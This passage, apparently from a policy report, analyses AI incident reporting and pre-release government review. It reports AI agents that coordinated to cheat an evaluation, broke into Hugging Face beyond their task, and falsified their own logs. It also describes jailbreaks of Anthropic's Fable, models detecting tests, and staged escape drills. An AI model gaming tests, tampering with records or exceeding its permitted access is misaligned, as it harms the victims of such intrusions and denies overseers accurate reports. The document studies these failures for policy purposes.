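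### The outside investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received impossible tasks by mistake. One agent became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail the test, because the results could help the others. The agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical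 and outside their task, but they joined in because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, as early accounts claimed. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that counted as answers, but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also read their logs to check how they had obtained each code.

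Hiding the answers better would not have stopped the agents, because they already had the codes and were trying to disguise how they got them. OpenAI could have concentrated on that measure if the agents had only been trying to get the answers.

At least 20 percent of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, the agent succeeded at least once in making the log show a different command from the one it had run. All the examples the investigators saw were small, but they complicate any investigation that relies on an AI system's own logs, as incident-reporting laws usually must.

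OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and didn't pay them. But they spent only six days on site in total, while OpenAI was still working out what had happened. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the report.

Their work concentrated on 7 to 13 July. It did not cover the incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how well OpenAI investigated and repaired the problem, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The admissions are believable because a company has little reason to invent such failures, but OpenAI could have left some out. The security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings, although OpenAI had hired it to assist the company's lawyers.

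### What is still unclear

Soon after the breach, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders would need answered. OpenAI's report covers several of them, including how the company detected the breach, how long that took, whether similar events had happened before, and which safeguards were switched off. None of the state reporting laws would have required that much detail.

The report doesn't fully explain why people who saw the warnings failed to stop the tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. The report also doesn't set a date for using the models again. Each use has to meet its own restrictions on network access and monitoring.

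The public account has also changed. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. He doesn't regard such changes as a failure of public reporting, provided that companies date and explain their corrections. That seems right for an investigation of this size, and it suggests that a regulator should expect the first report to be incomplete. A law that requires only one short statement within days would leave the least reliable version on record.

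### Whether California law applied

California had the only state reporting law in force when the breach happened. Only the law's category for models that deceive their developers could have applied, and Arnold and Llerena doubted that the breach met every part of it.

In July it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The falsified logs that Wijk and colleagues found strengthen the case for deception. An agent that alters its record to fool a scoring program is arguably deceiving the developer that relies on the score. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool only the software, not the staff. The agents also made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, which the company could read.

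Arnold and Llerena mainly doubted whether the breach demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", as the law requires. The law doesn't explain how large an increase is material. Hundreds of agents secretly cooperating in an attack arguably should raise estimates of catastrophic risk, but almost any advance in a model's abilities could also raise them a little. Pho reported that California officials said the breach did not meet the reporting threshold.

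The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so a repeat of the Hugging Face breach would raise the same doubts there. The state laws require reports to state officials, so they would not have helped Australia, where OpenAI waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

### The European inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. They dispute whether the breach did enough harm to count as a serious incident, and whether the AI Act covers a breach that happened during testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market (MLex, 2026). Real-world testing isn't exempt, but it is unclear whether the exemption still applies when a model leaves a closed test and attacks a real company.

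Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting rules. Herbosch (2026) takes the opposite view of this breach in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that the Act may not cover future ones. DIGITAL SME points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, has been released in Europe. That weakens the argument for an exemption, although the other model, which OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage.

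OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. According to Euractiv, the company filed no formal report about RubyGems or about a German-language website that its agents had used as an improvised forum.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the breach. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily and that the office had judged them insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

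The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December, although press reports often call this an investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales.

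Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring the office's requests or answering them misleadingly. The office can therefore press for details even while lawyers argue about whether the original report was compulsory. California's law doesn't provide this power. The EU office has been slow, however, and its officials were still reading the companies' answers nearly five months after the breach.

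### What publication changed

OpenAI began its repairs before it told the public. On 6 July it privately told the maker of the package server's software about one vulnerability. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, cut off the sandboxes' outgoing network access and removed the package server from that research environment. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the internal model, though it found and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July. OpenAI took these steps because it had discovered the problem, and it would probably have taken them even if it had never published anything.

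The later changes are harder to attribute. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* lists stronger isolation for risky research, tighter limits on internet access, more monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and training that teaches agents to stop when a task is impossible. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) records that OpenAI stopped developing and testing advanced models for two weeks in August. By then OpenAI was under pressure from governments and the press, which may have made the response larger or faster, but it also had good reasons of its own to act after losing control of hundreds of agents.

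The clearest effect of publication was at Anthropic, which searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found three break-ins that it had missed for months. The timing strongly suggests that the announcement prompted the search. This is only one example, though, and even after the search, Anthropic took until late September to detect the false police tip that its model had sent in July.

Publicity may also have changed how OpenAI reports incidents. The company apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In mid-September, days after the researchers published their account of RubyGems, OpenAI announced an internal framework for faster reporting and revealed more incidents. The timing suggests outside pressure, but OpenAI may already have been preparing the framework.

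### The incidents nobody reported

These cases show what other developers can learn from a company's detailed public account, but not what a legal duty to disclose would produce. OpenAI chose to write a long technical report and invite outsiders in, whereas a company complying reluctantly with California's law could send a few sentences to a state agency. A mandate would do the most good at companies that now say nothing, and the 2026 record contains no information about them.

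OpenAI and Anthropic account for six of the seven entries in the table but, as with the crash reports for automated cars, that may only mean that they search harder for incidents and publish more of them.

The incidents also raise doubts about pre-release review. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so a review triggered by release would not have examined it. DW reports that the US government delayed the launch of GPT-5.6, which came out in July, yet agents using a version of GPT-5.6 still took part in the break-in. Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. More testing by more organisations could cause more incidents of this kind unless someone checks that the test environments are secure.

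The harm in these cases was limited, which fits the hope that early failures will be small enough to learn from. Noticing the failures was the bigger problem. OpenAI took eight days to detect the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic took months to find its break-ins. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but it wasn't using them in the test.

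## Pre-release review of AI models in practice

In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the US government began examining the newest models before their public release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By late June the White House was urging Meta to join them (Hale, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, 2026). These reviews have covered only a few models, and the government has published very little about them.

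### What the executive order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. He had abandoned an earlier version, which Lawfare attributes partly to fears that "voluntary" review would become licensing. The final order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) notes that earlier drafts gave it 90 days.

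Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), the process starts with classified tests of how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they might be companies that run critical infrastructure. The public launch may come later than this partner release.

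On paper, this is the weakest form of pre-release review because every step is voluntary. The order gives officials no power to block a release and doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. It also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if reviewers have too little time. The focus on hacking leaves another gap, because a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking wouldn't count as a covered model.

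### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

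The government did this through export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, rather than through the new executive order. The model was already on the market, so the episode was closer to a product recall than to pre-release review.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Fortune (2026) reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models and use them maliciously.

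Anthropic thought this was an overreaction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic later tested other models, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. If that is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers.

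Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several private groups helped Anthropic attack Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had warned that narrower jailbreaks would probably be found, and a report of one reached the government within three days of release. The earlier testing still had value, since a universal jailbreak would have been far more serious. But the improvement to Fable's safeguards came from an outsider reporting a failure, which is how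 incident disclosure is supposed to work.

### A limited launch for GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

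OpenAI complied on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 companies got access, after OpenAI spent a month previewing the model to the government. OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the launch, but not that officials would have to approve each customer.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over access. In a memo obtained by The Information, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly only that it had told the government about the partners' participation. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company described a process in which it supplied names and officials gave feedback.

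OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and objected to making it permanent, partly because it kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. The company announced a general release in early July. Altman then called the process "very productive", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

It is hard to tell what the delay achieved. OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human experts during the limited launch, so it may have found and fixed some weaknesses. But neither Axios nor Roytburg and Nolan report any change that government reviewers asked for. Any confidential review is hard to judge because outsiders cannot distinguish a reviewer who finds nothing from one who prevents a disaster.

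### A framework that outsiders can't read

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to turn these improvised arrangements into a standard process. On 3 August an official confirmed that they had finished, without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day the administration briefed a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details.

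Companies that missed the briefing might not join the voluntary scheme because they didn't know what joining involved, industry sources told Semafor. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. The White House had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

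A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) still objected that there were no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. It also criticised letting the NSA director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess the models, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money, and that the government keep the final decision.

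Some of this secrecy is justified, because developers could train their models to do well on published tests and detailed results could help attackers. But those reasons don't apply to rules on how long a review can last, what evidence a developer must supply or how it can challenge a decision. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the order into effect, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on Fable and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong", but outsiders can't confirm this without a public report from CAISI.

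### Was this approval in all but name?

When Trump signed the order, Ball said the voluntary programme was licensing in practice. In late June, he wrote in Hyperdimensional that events had proved him right. He also predicted that the government would say "no" to every general release until it had a safety standard, because officials would have no other way to feel confident that a model was safe.

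Critics with very different politics agreed with his main charge. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the process "a licensing system in disguise". The liberal Center for American Progress called it "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and warned that the president could use it against his enemies.

The administration rejects this description. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in August that the order tried to avoid being regulatory, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). He argued that formal regulation would badly damage the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours" after the government finished writing it. He wanted a flexible structure for companies and officials to share information and respond quickly to a breach.

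Officials have not always given that account. When Fable returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" it, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Legally, this was not approval, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone without breaking the executive order. But it had just watched the government force its main rival's best models off the market, so it would have had good reason to treat a request as an order. Ball's charge therefore seems mostly right, but his prediction was wrong. Before its framework was ready, the government let Fable return within days of his essay and raised no objection to the general release of GPT-5.6 soon afterwards.

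That was better for the companies than Ball had feared, but it isn't very reassuring about safety. If officials had no standard when they restricted the models, it is unclear what persuaded them to stop restricting them.

The threat of export controls behind the system also affects some companies more than others. Export controls cut Americans off from Fable only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users, so a company with better identity checks might have kept its American customers.

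### What outside testers have found

The clearest case of outside testing improving a model's safeguards before release is described in Anthropic's 2025 *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Anthropic let US and UK government testers attack several versions of its classifiers before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic then redesigned the system to resist that whole type of attack.

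The testers found a serious weakness and the company fixed it before anyone was harmed, which is what supporters of review hope for. The testing was voluntary, so the case also shows that outside review can help even when reviewers can't block a release. But Anthropic chose to cooperate and to publish what happened, so the case is weak evidence of how a reluctant company would behave.

Outside testers can also show how quickly a danger is growing. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both of these OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help and with no deliberately planted weakness to exploit. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful version of the model that the government had restricted in June, never took over this network. No model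 had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Claude Mythos Preview did in April.

These results give some support to OpenAI's judgement in June that Sol had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety policy. In OpenAI's tests, Sol had found the beginnings of an attack on Firefox and Chrome but hadn't produced a working one. AISI's results also support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models as critical. An independent check is valuable because a developer has an interest in rating its own model as less dangerous.

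However, the Astra tests don't show how easily a customer could break into a real company. AISI ran them with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Switching off the safeguards is a sensible way to find out what a model could do if they failed, but a government deciding whether to allow a release also needs to know how likely they are to fail and how quickly someone would notice.

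### Why a good result can mislead

A test of a model's behaviour is less informative if the model can distinguish it from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that gap may well have closed.

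A model that recognises a test may behave differently. In an automated audit described in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of transcripts. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Anthropic's models attacked real companies that they had been told were part of a simulation.

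This matters less for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a network clearly has the skill to do so, whatever it believes about its surroundings. It matters much more for judging whether a model will obey its limits once it is in use. A model could behave well in every test and badly later, and reviewers might have no way to tell.

Reviewers also have limited time and money. The order allows 30 days at most, while users keep trying new things for as long as a model is available. CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million, but Axios cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the administration's own AI plan. Ball cites reports that CAISI's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the spring. He also says officials hired a new director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired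 them within days. The results of pre-release review in 2026 therefore partly reflect underfunding and disorganisation.

More money wouldn't solve every problem. Even if a classifier blocks 99 percent of attempts, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic says the few answers that get past its new classifier aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, the system's safety depends on noticing someone who makes 100 attempts, which is partly why Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days. A pre-release review can check that such monitoring exists, but not whether it will catch real attackers.

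The way people use a model can also produce abilities that a test of one copy would miss. In June, OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. A few weeks later, Sol was one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents worked together. OpenAI's judgement may have been correct but a poor guide to what a large group of agents could do.

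In one of its reports, CAISI described monitoring after deployment as "a crucial practice for confident, wide-spread AI adoption". The research institute Data & Society (2026) quoted this when it criticised the White House for planning to concentrate on laboratory tests.

### Danger before release

Even perfect pre-release tests could come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that pre-release testing makes most sense for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended, even during training.

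Theft is especially hard to undo. A company can end the risks from offering a model to customers or using it internally by stopping those uses, but the risk of theft remains for as long as the company keeps the weights. A reviewer's recommendation against release would not change that risk.

METR's argument looked fairly speculative when it appeared, but the Hugging Face break-in, led by a model that OpenAI never planned to release, confirmed an important part of it. METR still considers pre-release tests probably necessary, because they can prevent harms such as customers using a model to commit cybercrime or learn how to make weapons of mass destruction.

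Making release the trigger for review also affects the quality of the work. Launches are already rushed, and every week of delay costs money, so if a safety report must be finished before launch, staff will be under great pressure to finish it quickly, even if its quality suffers. A developer could also avoid review by not releasing its best model, which might be attractive if the model's main use was helping to build the next one. The public would then know less about the most capable systems.

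### Moving review earlier

Reviews could instead take place before a company starts using a model internally, or while it is still training the model. METR recommends testing for dangerous abilities at least before widespread internal use, and trying to forecast a model's abilities before training it. The executive order lets developers ask the government to assess models "under development", but it doesn't require them to ask, and the 30 days of access depend on a planned release to partners.

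Earlier review would cover more of the danger, but it is harder to carry out. A release involves a definite product and date, while a model in training changes constantly, and a company may have many versions it will never sell. If every version needed a review before anyone could use it, reviewers would either delay ordinary research or work too quickly to learn much. More outsiders would also need access to secret models. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could become targets if they held sensitive details about models.

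Reviewing companies on a fixed schedule would avoid some of these problems. For instance, reviewers could examine a company's most capable model every three months, whether or not the company planned to release it. The company would have less reason to rush and couldn't escape review by keeping a model private. Reviewers could also ask for an extra examination if an internal model became much more capable than anything on the market.

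With a fixed schedule, however, the results for one model have to serve as evidence about the next until reviewers return. That is reasonable if models improve slowly and their safeguards are stronger than they currently need to be, but risky if models improve quickly. In AISI's tests, models first succeeded on the easy network in April and were succeeding repeatedly on the hardest one by December. A quarterly schedule would have allowed only two or three reviews in between, and a model that became dangerous just after one review could have been in use for almost three months before the next.

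Reviewers would also have to look at more than the model. Before the Hugging Face break-in, a test of hacking skill would have shown only that OpenAI's agents were good at hacking, which the company already knew. An inspector could have asked why staff let the agents' test continue after an alarm, but only if the inspector knew about the alarm, which OpenAI had no clear duty to disclose.

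## Conditions under which compulsory disclosure improves safety

Even if the law had required OpenAI to disclose that alarm, the report might have changed nothing. For disclosure to improve safety, someone has to notice an event, the law has to cover it, and the developer has to report it truthfully. The evidence then has to survive until an independent investigator can examine it, the developer has to repair the fault, and other developers have to hear about it.

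Losses at each step compound. If each of the six steps up to the repair succeeds 80 percent of the time, given that the earlier ones did, only 26 percent of events lead to a repair. If developers report just 20 percent of the events they should, and the other five steps stay at 80 percent, the figure falls to 7 percent, below the roughly 11 percent that disclosure needed to match review in the earlier numerical example. Doubling the reporting rate to 40 percent would double the number of repairs, while perfecting any other step would increase it by only a quarter.

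Developers also fix many faults without a report or outside investigation, so the total number of repairs would be higher, but they would make those repairs even without a law.

Much of the advice on improving these steps dates from autumn 2026. In September GovAI, a research organisation, made seven recommendations to lawmakers. In October three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published guidance for developers titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). (NIST sets technical standards, CISA works on cybersecurity, and "super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.) Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes that the guidance is meant especially for unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, the kind that broke into Hugging Face. All ten practices in the guidance are voluntary,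 including notifying the government.

### Noticing the event

The known incidents may be a small share of the total. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, and nobody has the records needed to count them.

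METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because the tests produce too much data for people to read. The federal guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone and recommends testing them. There is some evidence that such testing is worthwhile. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

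A law could require drills of this kind. An auditor could arrange for an agent to attempt a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty, then see whether anyone noticed. If staff caught 18 of 20 staged attempts, their true detection rate would probably be between 68 and 99 percent. A regulator could then estimate how many real escapes the company was missing, which it can't do from incident reports alone. The estimate would be somewhat too low, since auditors would mostly stage kinds of escape they already knew about.

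The reporting period could also start earlier. A developer in California has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it gains time by being slow to understand its own alarms. The FAA's protection for pilots who report violations uses a stricter test, with the period starting when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation. Under a similar rule for AI, the period would start once a developer had a clear alarm, even if the developer ignored it.

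### Which events count

Under the federal guidance, agents cause a control incident when they take significant uninstructed actions that compromise their operator's limits, including during development and testing. A control near miss is an event that does not become a control incident but creates "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

By these definitions, OpenAI probably had a near miss on 8 May, when an agent attacked the company's package server and failed. It had a control incident by 26 May, when agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. That was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and an internal team noticed some of the activity at about that time. If reporting under the federal definition had been compulsory, it could have produced a much earlier warning than the state laws would, provided the team recognised what it was seeing.

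The definition would not be enough for a statute. It excludes actions that an outsider tricks an agent into taking and doesn't cover the theft of a model's weights. It also depends on the word "significant", and the agencies have left a scoring system for severity to future work. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if nobody is harmed.

GovAI's first two recommendations are to make near misses reportable and to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Reporting near misses is the more disputed of the two. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that compulsory reports should cover only precisely defined events, and that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. The forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon,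 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and it took this position in May 2026, before the summer's break-ins became public. If the duty is too broad, the forum expects officials to receive so many reports that they overlook the serious ones. It also expects companies to share less with each other if doing so might trigger a legal duty to report.

Wei and Heim's finding that the near-miss systems in other industries tend to be voluntary gives the forum some support. But the forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and their voluntary channel is hard to assess. They agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says this led to "concrete safety and security improvements" in the first year, but its brief doesn't describe any. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government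 Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how companies were using the agreement. Governments weren't part of the pilot.

The channel doesn't seem to have helped much in the summer of 2026 either, since Anthropic searched its records for break-ins only after OpenAI's public announcement. But the OpenAI leaders responsible for incidents didn't understand the early warnings, so they could hardly have passed them on.

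The worry about too many reports seems exaggerated. NASA's aviation safety reporting system handles more than 10,000 reports a month, and there are only a few frontier developers. A state emergency office without AI specialists might well struggle, but it could hire some.

A reasonable compromise would be for developers to report a near miss individually if only one safeguard, or luck, had prevented a control incident, and to list the rest in a periodic summary. California already requires large developers to send it quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as Charnock and colleagues note, and the state could require those summaries to list near misses too. Sorting near misses would take judgement, and companies would sometimes get it wrong, but an auditor could check the summary later, which wouldn't be possible if companies kept near misses in a voluntary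 channel.

### The legal cost of candour

A recent federal investigation gives companies a reason to be careful about what they write down. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether the two companies had violated consumer protection law. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later in October.

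The incidents were so widely known that the FTC might have investigated no matter how little the companies had published. But developers' lawyers will have noticed that an internal account of which safeguards failed, and when engineers knew about the failures, is the evidence that the FTC, a plaintiff or a prosecutor would want.

GovAI recommends pilot schemes for safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* makes a similar proposal, to protect companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. "Safe harbour" can mean several things, though, and they cost victims very different amounts:

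| What the developer gains by reporting promptly | What victims lose |
|---|---|
| No fine for the incident itself | No compensation, since fines go to the government, but perhaps some deterrence |
| Officials keep the report out of public records | The chance to learn about the harm, unless the developer must also tell them directly |
| Nobody can use the report as evidence in court | Easy proof of what the company knew, though they can still demand the logs and emails behind it |
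| No liability for the harm | Their compensation |

Giving developers immunity from liability for the incidents they report goes too far. A developer could let its AI agents damage another company's systems, file a report, and leave the victim to pay for the damage. Keeping the report out of court is more defensible, because the developer could still be held liable for what it did.

A safe harbour that keeps developers' reports out of court might even increase the amount victims recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each victim of a break-in loses $10 million. A victim who sues has a 60 percent chance of recovering the money if the developer's report can be used as evidence, and a 30 percent chance if it can't. If developers report 20 percent of break-ins without the safe harbour, and the other victims never find out who attacked them, the average victim recovers $1.2 million. If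 the safe harbour raises the reporting rate to 70 percent, the average rises to $2.1 million, but if it raises the rate only to 30 percent, the average falls to $0.9 million. In this example, the safe harbour must at least double the reporting rate to avoid hurting victims, and it helps them only if developers have to tell them what happened.

Lawmakers would also need to deny immunity for some behaviour, as the FAA does for pilots who deliberately break a rule. A developer that knew its test environment was leaking and carried on shouldn't escape a fine by reporting the result. Nor should one that reports only after learning that a journalist has the story.

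A state can offer only part of this protection. California could promise not to fine a developer, but it can't stop the FTC from issuing subpoenas or the European Commission from demanding documents. A safe harbour against federal agencies would have to come from Congress.

### Finding the reports that nobody filed

A safe harbour does little if a company can stay silent without risk. Regulators could look for unreported incidents in several ways.

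One way to find unreported incidents is to audit a random sample of records, as federal inspectors did with hospital patients' files. If one in every 1,000 agent runs contained an unreported escape, a sample of 3,000 runs would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in 100,000 did, the chance would be about 3 percent. Because random sampling is likely to miss such rare failures, an auditor looking for them would do better to review the company's own alarms and check what staff did about each. At OpenAI, that would have led the auditor to the alarm of 27 June and the advice to let the test continue.

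Illinois's annual audits, which don't begin until 2028, could include this kind of check because auditors will see unredacted material. The federal guidance recommends that developers work with independent auditors now but doesn't require it.

Employees often know about an incident before any auditor does. California's SB 53 protects staff from retaliation for reporting certain dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains a package server and notices agents leaving each other notes on it may not qualify. A law meant to uncover hidden incidents should protect anyone who sees one, including contractors.

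Victims and outside researchers also expose incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the activity on RubyGems. The federal guidance recommends that developers set up a channel for reports from outsiders, and California accepts incident reports from the public. But victims may not know whose agent attacked them, as Hugging Face didn't at first. More reliable attribution of agents, which GovAI recommends, would help a regulator match a victim's report to a developer.

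With enough matched reports, a regulator could estimate how many incidents it had missed, using the same method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose developers report 30 break-ins in a year and victims report 20, with ten appearing on both lists. Developers then reported half of the break-ins that victims reported. If they also reported half of all break-ins, there were 60 in total. The two lists together cover 40 of them, so nobody reported the other 20.

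The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to notice the same conspicuous break-ins. It also leaves out incidents that affect no one outside the company. To find those, the regulator has to depend on audits and employees.

### Keeping the evidence

Under the state laws, a company could meet its reporting deadline and then delete the logs that would explain the event, a problem LaRoche calls the "forensic gap." GovAI wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs and a reconstruction of what the agents did, but the guidance is voluntary.

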